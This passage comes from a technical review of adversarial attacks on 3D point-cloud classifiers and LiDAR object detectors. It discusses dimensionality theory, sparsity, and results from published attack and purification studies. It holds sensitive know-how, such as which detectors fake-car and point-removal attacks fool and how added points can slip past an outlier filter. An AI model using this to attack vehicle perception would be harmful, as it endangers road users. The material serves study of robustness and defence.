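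The growth also depends on capping each coordinate separately. If the cap $\delta$ applies to the total $\ell_2$ distance instead, the strongest attack changes the output by $\delta \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. With weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, this equals $\delta$ in any dimension, so additional coordinates give the attacker no advantage.

The linear explanation fits PointNet poorly because of its max pooling. With 1,024 features, at most 1,024 points normally have a nonzero gradient, even in a cloud of 100,000.

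The attacks that move few points also suggest that some coordinates have much more influence than others. Besides the 36 points for PointNet, Kim and colleagues needed to move an average of only 45 for PointASNL and 59 for PointNet++. Thirty-six points have 108 coordinates, and if all 3,072 coordinates had equal weights, moving those 108 would have about 1/28 of the effect of moving them all by the same amount. Alonso and colleagues name reliance on a few critical points as another source of weakness, which may well be right, but it would be a weakness in low dimensions too.

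### Why a rare mistake can be close to everything

Another argument uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces in which almost all points lie close to any region that isn't too small. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, the squared coordinates of a point add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a cap that covers 1% of the sphere. In three dimensions, the cap begins at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 3,072 dimensions, it begins at about 0.04. Most of the sphere lies near height zero, so a random point is typically only about 0.04 from a point the classifier gets wrong.

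Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a theorem. A cap is the arrangement that keeps mistakes farthest from the other points, so it gives an upper limit for every classifier. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

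where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, about 2.3 for $p = 0.99$.

"Adversarial Spheres" tested the idea on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, one sphere per class. After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a PGD attack restricted to the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In the runs with 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no mistakes once the networks were fully trained.

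The mistakes were avoidable, however, even in high dimensions. A simpler network, with a structure suited to spheres and unlimited training points, learned a perfect boundary in the same 500 dimensions and had no adversarial examples. The theorem applies only to models that make some mistakes.

Real data leave networks even more room to improve. For MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of mistakes that covered 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had mistakes at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry didn't force them to be that close.

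### A guarantee that needs spread-out data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. Scale all $n$ inputs to lie between 0 and 1, so that every input is a point in a cube. Assume that the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, and that the probability density of the class never exceeds $U$, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U = 1$. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

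$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

(The original theorem prints $2\pi$ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, point out the error, and the proof gives $\pi$.)

With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is 99.3%. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but the more dimensions there are, the less each coordinate has to change to cover a distance of 1. The typical shift per coordinate is 0.018 with 3,072 coordinates and 0.0017 with 360,000.

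The theorem holds for point clouds but is practically useless because $U$ is so large. The points of a chair lie on its surface, which has no volume, so the density would be infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening such data by adding a little noise. Suppose the thickened surface of a chair fills a tenth of the box around it. The chance that 1,024 points placed at random in the box all land there is $10^{-1024}$, so $U$ is at least $10^{1024}$. The formula then guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 27, which typically shifts each coordinate by half the box's width. A class contains many different chairs, but allowing for $10^{100}$ of them would lower this distance only to 26.

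Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels, and proved that this doesn't change the best robustness any classifier could achieve. The $\ell_2$ distance needed to fool the classifier grows by a factor of $b$, which is the same change per pixel. Normally trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged images, but the proof shows that better training could have prevented this.

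Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs) with MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 inputs). Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images. Because of results like these, Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, advises looking at the intrinsic dimension of data, which may be far below the number of inputs. For instance, a few numbers can describe the shape of a plain bottle, and beyond that, the thousands of coordinates in its point cloud only reflect where the points fell on its surface.

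### Directions that lead off the surface

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) focus on codimension, the number of input directions that lead away from the set on which the data lie. If the data form a $k$-dimensional set in a $d$-dimensional space, the codimension is $d - k$. A network trains on examples from the set, but to be robust it must be right everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the set. This surrounding region has all $d$ dimensions, and the training examples provide little information about most of it.

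For data on a flat two-dimensional surface of area $A$, with $m$ training examples, their bound on the share of the region that lies within $\epsilon$ of any example simplifies to

$$\frac{2\pi}{d} \cdot \frac{m\,\epsilon^2}{A}$$

One test problem has two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 apart, with 450 training examples in all. For $\epsilon = 1$, the examples cover at most 29% of the region when the codimension is 10, and at most 0.7% when it is 500.

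In another test, the classes were two circles in a plane, with radii of 1 and 3, and the researchers embedded the plane in spaces of increasing dimension. The task stayed the same, but ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, classified nearly all of the same adversarial examples correctly. High codimension therefore helps the attacker only if the classifier performs badly on points away from the data.

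Part of the reason is specific to this set-up. The added coordinates are zero in every training example, so gradient descent never adjusts the weights attached to them. Those weights keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. Point clouds have no such unused coordinates.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of the attacks. With a codimension of 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of pointing directly away from the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. With a codimension of 500, the figure was 93%, but almost any random direction would also be within 10 degrees. Only the low-dimensional result therefore shows that attacks point away from the data more often than random directions do.

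If a point cloud has $N$ points on a fixed surface, each point can move along the surface in two independent directions and off it in one. Moving points along the surface gives another valid sample of the same object, and this accounts for $2N$ directions. The other $N$ directions lead off the surface, so the codimension is $N$. With 1,024 points, there are 2,048 directions along the surface and 1,024 off it. The codimension grows with the number of points but stays at a third of the total dimension. In the circle experiment, by contrast, the data kept a single dimension while the codimension rose to 500. Some of the $N$ outward directions also lead to valid shapes, because moving many points together can turn one plausible chair into another.

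Moving points off the surface seems to help an attacker. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) note in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* that attacks succeed less often when they must put the points back on the surface after moving them. However, Alonso and colleagues suspect that networks also overreact to harmless changes along the surface, such as changes in how the points are spaced. If so, codimension can't fully explain why attacks work.

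### The same pictures at four resolutions

The most systematic experiment on dimension uses images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, which kept the content the same while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 480,000. The three tasks were to identify 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 dishes, and which of ten AI image generators had produced a picture. For each task and resolution, they trained four types of network, each with no defence and with three different defences, for a total of 192 networks.

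They then used PGD to search for the smallest successful change to each image, and recorded the mean squared error (MSE) that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This is the squared change averaged over all inputs, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by the number of inputs and taking the square root gives the total $\ell_2$ distance. The table shows both for the most robust network at each resolution:

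| Task | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | MSE, millionths | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| | total distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Dishes | MSE, millionths | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| | total distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | MSE, millionths | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| | total distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as dimension increases. The MSE fell by a factor of 6 to 22, but the number of inputs grew by a factor of 39, so the total distance rose in all three tasks. For the dishes, it rose for all 16 combinations of network and defence, but for the AI generators, it clearly fell for seven of the 16.

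For images, the average change per pixel is probably the fairer measure because it better reflects what a viewer sees. If a picture were enlarged from 64 to 400 pixels by repeating pixels, a change that looked the same would have 6.25 times the total distance. The measured distances grew only 1.3 to 2.6 times, so the networks did become easier to fool, in the sense that a smaller change per pixel was enough.

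It is unclear why the attacks needed less change per pixel at higher resolutions. The study estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by drawing boxes around at least 30,000 altered copies of the class's images. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels (again 3,072 inputs), the average class filled about $10^{-1067}$ of the cube. At that volume, Shafahi's formula would guarantee adversarial examples only for an MSE above 0.25, hundreds of times more than the attacks needed. The share per dimension shrank further at higher resolutions. The theorem can't explain the trend, because the data violate its assumptions more strongly at the resolutions where the attacks need less change per pixel.

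The meaning of "dimension" is less clear for one of the four network types, which uses CLIP, an image model that resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Its classifier therefore always received the same number of inputs, yet the MSE needed to fool the undefended version still fell by a factor of 6.5 for the dishes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

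In some cases, targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, also needed less MSE relative to untargeted ones as resolution rose. For the seeds, the ratio averaged 3.8 at the lowest resolution and 2.25 at the highest. For the AI generators, it fell at first but ended slightly higher than it began.

### What more points change

A sharper photo can reveal new detail, such as the texture of a seed. When researchers sample 4,096 points instead of 1,024 from the same computer model, they mostly get more points on a surface the network could already see. (A denser LiDAR scan of a real street can show new detail, such as the legs of a distant pedestrian.)

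The toy classifier from earlier shows what extra points do to an attack. To turn the bottle into a bowl, the attacker has to close a gap of 0.4 between the greatest height, set by point A, and the greatest distance from the axis, set by point B. Now replace each of the four points with several identical copies. To lower the greatest height, the attacker has to move every copy of A, but pushing a single copy of B outwards is enough to raise the greatest distance. The smallest changes that close the gap are:

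| Copies of each point | Coordinates | Largest shift of a point | Total $\ell_2$ distance | Typical shift per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.035 |

As the number of points increases, the attack becomes harder when measured by total distance, easier when measured by the average change per coordinate, and neither when measured by the largest shift. Every row uses the same object and classifier. For a physical object, the largest shift is the easiest of the three to interpret, because it is the farthest any point would have to be from where the sensor should have measured it.

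Few experiments vary the number of points. Wen and colleagues suggest that an attack's strength depends on how many points it can adjust, which is a form of the dimension argument, but their own test gives this little support. They ran their attack, which penalizes changes in curvature, on clouds of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 points, and both its success rate and the smoothness of the altered shapes stayed fairly stable. However, the attack has no fixed limit on distance, so the smallest successful change could have grown or shrunk even though the success rate stayed stable. A point-cloud version of the image study would have to train the same network on clouds of different sizes and report the smallest successful change for each, using several measures.

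Attacks can only show that a successful change exists within some distance. In *3DVerifier*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) instead calculate how far every point can move with the label guaranteed to stay the same. Their method replaces each nonlinear step of the network with upper and lower linear bounds, follows these bounds through all the layers, and searches for the largest shift at which the correct class still scores highest. They applied it to PointNet models with 64, 512 and 1,024 points.

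In verification, high dimensionality clearly disadvantages the defender. An attacker needs one gradient per step, whereas a verifier must account for every possible combination of shifts. Mu and colleagues report that an earlier verifier, 3DCertify, ran out of memory on large point-cloud networks. The guaranteed distance is only a lower limit, and the bounds can become looser as the input grows. A smaller guarantee for a cloud with more points may therefore reflect a less precise calculation, even if the network is no easier to fool.

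## Does sparsity make attacks easier?

Darabi and colleagues attribute the larger attack surface to sparsity as well as dimensionality. "Sparse" can mean that most of the space in a scan is empty, that a distant object returns only a few points, or that a network's output depends on a small share of the points it receives. Empty space matters mainly when an attacker adds points, and low point counts mainly when an attacker removes them. Reliance on a few points has more to do with the network than with the data.

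### Empty space

How empty a scan looks depends on the size of the cells. *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes a grid for KITTI that covers 70.4 metres ahead of the car, 80 metres from side to side and 4 metres of height, with voxels 5 centimetres wide and long and 10 centimetres high. The number of voxels is

$$\frac{70.4}{0.05} \times \frac{80}{0.05} \times \frac{4}{0.1} = 1{,}408 \times 1{,}600 \times 40 \approx 90 \text{ million}$$

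Even if all 120,000 or so points of a scan lay in this region and each occupied its own voxel, 99.87% of the voxels would be empty. On VoxelNet's coarser grid, which has 64 times fewer voxels, the same scan would leave only a little over 90% empty. The percentage therefore depends as much on the detector's grid as on the data.

Detectors mostly skip empty space and, according to *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), store and process only the occupied voxels. Adding a point to an empty voxel therefore gives the network another voxel to process. But attackers can add points because the input is a variable-length list, so they could do the same in a crowded scene.

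Much of the empty space is also useless to an attacker. Xiang and colleagues cite a result from the original PointNet work that every shape has an "upper bound", a larger set of positions that extra points can fill without changing any of the pooled features. For the toy bottle from earlier sections, whose greatest height is 0.9 and greatest distance from the axis is 0.5, this region is a cylinder. Even if an attacker added a million points inside it, the model would still classify the shape as "bottle".

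A new point inside the upper bound also has a gradient of zero, which gives a gradient attack no direction to move it. This may be why the adding attack by Zhang and colleagues, which starts its new points at random positions, was weak. With 32 extra points, it lowered PointNet's accuracy only from 89.2% to about 84%. The attack by Kim and colleagues, which starts its new points on top of existing ones, did far better with about the same number of points, although the two attacks also had different distance limits.

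A point added outside the upper bound can change the model's output, but if it is far from the object, it has no neighbours and a simple filter can find it. An image has no isolated points like this, because every position holds a pixel. An attacker targeting a real sensor has even less freedom, because false points can only lie along the laser's beams.

### Few points on distant objects

The density of LiDAR points falls with the square of the distance, so a car that returns 1,000 points at 10 metres returns about 40 at 50 metres. *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction* (2020) gives the vertical spacing of KITTI's laser beams as 0.4 degrees, which puts the rows of points 14 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 37 centimetres apart at 53 metres. A car 1.5 metres high therefore gets about eleven rows at 20 metres and about four at 53 metres.

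Measurements show the same decline. *Are We Hungry for 3D LiDAR Data for Semantic Segmentation?* (2020) reports that in SemanticKITTI, more than 60% of the points lie within 10 metres of the sensor and fewer than 10% lie between 30 and 70 metres, although that outer ring has 40 times the area. Small objects return even fewer points. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark for roadside sensors, found that a bicycle at about 20 metres returns roughly as many points as a car at 40. By the square law, a bicycle would therefore return about a quarter as many points as a car at the same distance, or only about ten at 50 metres.

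Whether a high point count protects an object depends on what limits the attacker:

| The attacker may | Car at 10 m, 1,000 points | Car at 50 m, 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| delete 20 points | 2% lost | 50% lost |
| delete 10% of the points | 10% lost | 10% lost |
| move every point by up to 10 cm | all 1,000 can move | all 40 can move |

Density clearly helps the defender only in the first row. In the other two, the attacker's budget grows with the number of points. The near car may still be easier to recognise after losing 10% of its points, because 900 points describe a shape better than 36 do, but the attacker also had more points to choose from.

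A laser that jams a whole window of angles is not limited to a fixed number of points. Sato and colleagues removed 96% of the points on one recent sensor, and the same rate would leave 40 points on the near car and one or two on the distant one. A detector can find a distant car from 40 points spread over it in the usual way, but in their test the detector almost always missed a car 12 metres away.

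Even without an attack, detectors do worse on objects with few points, as *3D Cascade RCNN* (2022) notes. A high attack success rate against distant objects, which have fewer points, therefore partly reflects detections that were already weak.

More information per point can make up for some of the loss. *AevaScenes* (2026) uses a newer type of LiDAR that also measures how fast each point moves towards or away from the sensor. For moving vehicles 200 to 400 metres away with only 5 to 10 points each, adding these speeds raised the average precision (AP, the score for one class before averaging into mAP) of single-scan detectors by 27 to 37 percentage points. The benchmark contains no attacks, but an attacker faking such a vehicle would presumably have to fake plausible speeds as well.

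### Few points that decide the answer

A ModelNet40 shape has 1,024 points, so it isn't short of data, but PointNet's output depends only on a subset of them, called the critical points. Alonso and colleagues regard this dependence as a weakness.

Deleting critical points does less damage than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues removed the points that their estimate ranked as most important, one at a time, from a PointNet that started at 89.2% accuracy:

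| Points deleted, out of 1,024 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy left | 87.5% | 83.9% | 78.9% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Losing 40 points lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. By contrast, Kim and colleagues fooled the same type of network in most cases by moving an average of 36 points. The deletion attack by Zheng and colleagues did more damage than the table shows, but it also had to delete far more than 36 points.

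Max pooling may explain why moving points works better than deleting them. Deleting a critical point lowers the feature only to the second-largest value, which on a densely sampled surface often comes from a neighbour a few millimetres away. But moving a point outwards can raise the feature well above any value in the original shape, and no other point can lower it again. One badly placed point can therefore override a thousand good ones, and making the cloud denser doesn't prevent this. The attack needs only some room next to the object, not empty space across the whole scene.

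Critical points are also harder to identify than the definition implies. *DUP-Net* (2018) points out that the guarantee about them holds only for networks built like PointNet, with a single max-pooling step over separately processed points. Even for PointNet, *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) argues that the pooling layer doesn't reveal which points most affect the predicted class, because several more layers follow it. A point may supply many features that the final classifier hardly uses.

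Other networks base their decisions on more of the points. Kim and colleagues found DGCNN much harder to fool than PointNet on the same shapes, so the difference comes from the network or from how well the attack suits it.

### Keeping the points on the surface

If empty space helps an attacker, an attack should get weaker when its points have to stay on the object. Liu, Yu and Su (2019) tested this on PointNet and PointNet++ in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. They used ModelNet40 and a subset of 16 of its classes with clearly different shapes, because even people confuse some of the 40, such as chairs and stools. All attacks had full access to the network and started from shapes it classified correctly, and any wrong label counted as a success.

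Their basic attack took ten gradient steps, limited by the total $\ell_2$ distance. One variant capped the shift of each point at the average gap between neighbouring points. Another projected every point back onto the surface. If $t$ is a corner of the triangle from which a point was sampled and $n$ is the direction perpendicular to that triangle, the projection moves the altered point $p$ to

$$p - n\,\big(n \cdot (p - t)\big)$$

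This removes the part of the shift that leads off the surface. If the point then lies outside its triangle, the attack moves it back to the edge. These are the results on PointNet, with distances measured on the 16 classes:

| Attack | Average $\ell_2$ distance | Errors, 16 classes | Errors, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction on direction | 0.6 | 74.2% | 90.1% |
| Each shift capped at the average gap | 0.4 | 45.2% | 77.0% |
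| Points kept on the surface | 0.2 | 4.3% | 26.0% |

PointNet++ showed the same pattern, with errors falling from 92.2% to 4.6% on 16 classes and from 96.4% to 24.5% on 40.

The drop is large, but the projected changes were only a third the size. On a four-metre car, an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.6 moves a typical point by about 4 centimetres, and 0.2 moves it by about 1 centimetre. A weaker attack would cause fewer errors whichever way the points moved, and the middle row shows errors falling as the distance falls. A fair comparison would need an unrestricted attack with the same distance of 0.2.

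When Liu and colleagues raised the limit for the projected attack on the 40 classes, its success levelled off at 30% to 40%. This suggests that having to stay on the surface makes the attack less effective. But the attack was restricted further, because each point also had to stay inside its own triangle, which may be tiny.

*Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019), by the same team, relaxed both conditions. Points could slide to neighbouring triangles and leave the surface by up to 0.05, or 10 centimetres on the car. The attack succeeded in 89.8% of cases on PointNet and 98.8% on PointNet++, but only 34.5% on DGCNN. It also took 20 steps instead of 10, so the extra room doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, an attacker seems to need only a thin layer of space around the object, and the rest of the empty volume in a street scene adds little.

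The surface results also fit the codimension argument that directions leading away from the data make attacks easier. However, attacks that changed only where the points sit on a surface still succeeded 26.0% of the time on 40 classes.

### Easier to defend than images?

Liu and colleagues found that point-cloud networks are easy to attack. Contrary to the usual claim about sparsity, they also found these networks easier to defend than image networks, because a defender can remove suspicious points.

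They tried two such filters. One measures each point's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours and deletes the point if this is more than one standard deviation above the average for the shape. The other deletes the 100 points with the largest gradients, on the crude assumption that the attack moved those. For comparison, they also trained a network on shapes altered by a single gradient step. The table shows PointNet's error rates on the 16 classes:

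| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outliers deleted | 100 points with largest gradients deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, total distance limited | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Iterative, all points move equally far | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| A few points, large shifts | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Points kept on the surface | 4.3% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

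Both filters beat adversarial training against the iterative attacks, and deleting outliers caused only 2.6% of the clean shapes to be misclassified. Liu and colleagues explain this partly by the regular spacing of clean points, which makes a displaced one recognisable. Max pooling also helps the defender, because the attack does not move points that supply no feature. Once the filter has deleted the altered points, these unmoved points supply the features instead and still describe the object.

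This is a good argument about redundancy, but the experiment doesn't establish the comparison with images because the paper tested no image networks. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the filters, and an adaptive attacker could keep the altered points close to their neighbours.

The team's follow-up weakened the conclusion. It introduced attacks that deform a connected part of the shape or attach thin sticks to it, so that few points are isolated. On PointNet with all 40 classes, the three new attacks succeeded in 82% to 87% of cases after outlier removal. The older iterative attack, with a larger budget and 100 steps, succeeded in 56.9%, compared with 16.2% in the first study. Deleting more points wasn't a workable defense either, because removing nearly half of them made PointNet misclassify more than 20% of unaltered shapes.

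Real scans also lack the spare points and even spacing that these filters need. A defence that deletes 100 points can't be used on a car that returned only 40. Because the gaps between points grow with distance, a filter that uses one threshold for a whole street would tend to delete distant cars along with the outliers. The empty space in a sparse scan makes stray points easier to find, but having few returns makes it riskier to delete them.

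### Four detectors, five attacks

The most detailed study of density and attacks on LiDAR detectors is *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026). It compares an older and a newer detector of each main type. PointPillars and PillarNeSt group points into pillars, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels. Chandorkar and colleagues attacked all four on two datasets, nuScenes, recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR, and Waymo, recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR.

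Three of the attacks use the network's gradients to lower the confidence of its boxes, by adding, deleting or shifting points. A fourth also disturbs coordinates, but it aims at features inside the network, weakening those that matter most for detection and strengthening the rest. The fifth is LiDAttack, the black-box method that places points by trial and error. The table shows what share of its normal AP for cars each detector lost:

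| Detector | Add, nuScenes | Delete, nuScenes | Shift, nuScenes | Feature attack, nuScenes | LiDAttack, nuScenes | Shift, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxel) | 3.9% | 15.1% | 65.5% | 16.6% | −0.1% | 91.0% |
| FocalFormer3D (voxel) | 7.8% | 20.6% | 38.9% | 17.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% |
| PillarNeSt (pillar) | 32.2% | 24.6% | 20.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| PointPillars (pillar) | 85.4% | 25.9% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

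Shifting points hurt the voxel detectors most, while adding points hurt the pillar detectors most. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that voxel detectors rely on fine geometric detail, which small shifts destroy, while pillar detectors blur that detail but let added points distort a whole column. The newer detectors were no more robust overall. FocalFormer3D, which scores highest of the four without an attack, lost nearly 90% of its AP for cars when points were shifted on Waymo.

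Most of the damage came from missed objects. When a detector still found an object, the direction of its box lost more accuracy than its position or size did. Errors in direction could mislead software that predicts where a car will go next.

In tests by Gkillas and colleagues, LiDAttack cut SECOND's mAP on KITTI by a quarter. Chandorkar and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the LiDAttack column as evidence that detectors are robust to black-box attacks.

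### Does density protect a detector?

Chandorkar and colleagues argue that density and robustness are largely unrelated, and that dense scans even give an attacker more points to manipulate. They cite Waymo, where having twice as many laser beams as nuScenes didn't protect detectors against shifted points. The two voxel detectors lost more accuracy on Waymo than on nuScenes, while the pillar detectors lost about the same on both.

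But the two data sets differ in more than density. The detectors trained on different streets and traffic. nuScenes usually scores a predicted box by the distance between its centre and the true centre, while Waymo usually scores it by its overlap with the true box. If an attack shifts a box by 80 centimetres, the box could still count as correct under most of the nuScenes thresholds but wrong under Waymo's. The larger losses on Waymo may therefore come partly from the scoring.

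Comparing objects within the same data set is more informative, and denser objects were mostly harder to attack. Chandorkar and colleagues grouped objects by the number of points inside their boxes and measured how often each attack succeeded. They excluded objects that the detector missed before the attack, which removes a common source of inflated success rates. They counted an attack as successful if the label was wrong or the confidence fell below 0.15.

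For most pairs of detector and attack, success fell as the number of points rose. The study names these exceptions:

- Density made no difference when the attack shifted points against either voxel detector or added points against PointPillars.
- Denser objects were easier to attack in four cases: the feature attack on PointPillars and on CenterPoint (both on nuScenes), adding points against CenterPoint on Waymo, and shifting points against PillarNeSt on Waymo.

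"Largely orthogonal" is a poor summary of that pattern. The pattern itself also needs some caution, because the study counted the points after the attack. A car that was dense before the deletion attack removed nearly all its points is counted as sparse, so its failure makes sparse objects look vulnerable.

The results by distance don't depend on that count. Objects within 20 metres generally resisted attacks better than those at 20 to 35 or 35 to 50 metres, except against the shift and feature attacks, which worked at any distance. That exception fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a limit on how far each point may move gives a dense object no advantage.

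Results for small road users are also consistent with sparsity making attacks easier. On nuScenes, AP fell by a larger share for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for cars in 14 of the 16 combinations of detector and gradient-based attack. When the attack deleted points, for example, CenterPoint lost 15.1% of its AP for cars and 31.7% for the smaller road users. Small objects return fewer points, but they also have different shapes and leave less room for error in the bounding box, so the number of points is only one possible cause.

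A direct test would be to thin out one set of scans to several densities, for instance by dropping every second laser beam, then train a separate detector at each density and attack all of them under the same limits. Comparing results on nuScenes and Waymo can't replace this test.

### Adding, removing and shifting

Sparsity helps an attacker who adds points, mainly because detectors have learned to recognize objects from few points. A detector that has to find a distant car from ten points will also accept ten added points as evidence of a car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* exploited this to create false obstacles, using patterns of 5 to 200 points taken from partly hidden cars in KITTI.

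Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested whether newer detectors still fall for this. They simulated fake cars and hidden real ones in Waymo scans, with nine detectors and with limits based on published laser attacks. The table shows four of the nine. The fake cars have 500 to 1,000 points and a fixed place on the road, and the removal attack deletes 90% of the points in a window 60 degrees wide:

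| Detector | Scans used | Normal mAP | Fake cars detected | Real cars missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Among the nine detectors, those that were hardest to blind tended to be the easiest to fool with a fake object. Sparse fakes were much less convincing, however. MSF-8f's detection rate for fakes fell from 54% to 23% when they had only 100 to 200 points. An attacker benefits from the detector's tolerance for sparse objects, but still does better with a dense fake.

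Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors learn to accept inserted cars from a common training method, which copies objects from one scan and pastes them into another, often in places where a real sensor couldn't have seen them. As evidence, they report that adding a memory of earlier scans to one detector made every removal attack less successful but made fake-car attacks more successful in five of six settings. They didn't retrain the detectors without pasted objects, which would have tested the explanation directly.

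Sparsity most clearly helps an attacker who can remove only a limited number of points, because a distant car or a bicycle has few points to begin with. Even then, the effect depends on the detector. With nine tenths of the points in the window removed, PTT still found half of the targeted cars, while CenterPoint found fewer than a quarter. PTT uses 32 scans, so an object that is sparse in one scan may not be sparse in the data PTT receives.

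For small shifts, the number of points explains little, and the choice of detector and attack matters much more. It is unclear which type of detector is safer, because the two main comparisons contradict each other. Under shifts, PointPillars did far worse than the voxel detector SECOND in the tests by Gkillas and colleagues, but far better than the voxel detectors in the study by Chandorkar and colleagues. The two studies also found opposite results for added points. They used different attacks, data sets and voxel detectors, and Chandorkar and colleagues acknowledge that each attack suits some designs better than others.

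## Can the point cloud be cleaned before the model sees it?

Cleaning a point cloud before a classifier sees it, which researchers call purification, works well against attackers who don't know about the cleaning step. Attackers who took it into account cut the accuracy of an early method, DUP-Net, from 84.5% to zero, and most papers on newer methods report no comparable test. Purification is still attractive because it usually doesn't require changing the classifier. Other defences guarantee that a limited change to the point cloud can't alter the classifier's answer, but they reduce accuracy and take more computing time.

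The experiments below use single objects, mostly from ModelNet40, so they don't show how well these defences would work on a full street scan.

### Deleting suspicious points

The neighbour-distance filter from the previous section is a form of statistical outlier removal (SOR). For each point $x_i$, SOR computes the average distance to the $k$ nearest other points, a set written $N_k(x_i)$:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x_j \in N_k(x_i)} \|x_i - x_j\|$$

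If $\mu$ is the mean of these values over the whole cloud and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the filter keeps $x_i$ only if

$$d_i < \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

DUP-Net uses $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.1$. Suppose five points lie 1 centimetre apart along a straight edge, and an attacker adds a sixth point above the middle one. The table shows what happens at two different heights:

| | 3 cm above the edge | 1.3 cm above the edge |
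|---|---|---|
| $d_i$ of the two end points | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| $d_i$ of the three middle points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $d_i$ of the added point | 3.08 | 1.47 |
| Threshold $\mu + 1.1\sigma$ | 2.32 | 1.51 |
| Filter deletes the added point | yes | no |

The filter only checks whether a point is isolated. If the attacker put three points 1 centimetre apart in a row 3 centimetres above the edge, the filter would keep all three, because each would have two close neighbours.

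An even simpler defence deletes points at random. *APC* reports that this raised PointNet's accuracy from 0.0% to 79.7% against the shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues. That attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can restore the correct answer. Random deletion raised accuracy only to 24.4% against AdvPC, which optimises its changes to survive a reconstruction of the shape.

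### Rebuilding the surface

DUP-Net adds a second step to outlier removal. After the filter deletes the stray points, a network called PU-Net fills in new points until the cloud has 2,048. The filter is meant to remove the attacker's changes, and PU-Net is meant to put the remaining points back on a natural-looking surface.

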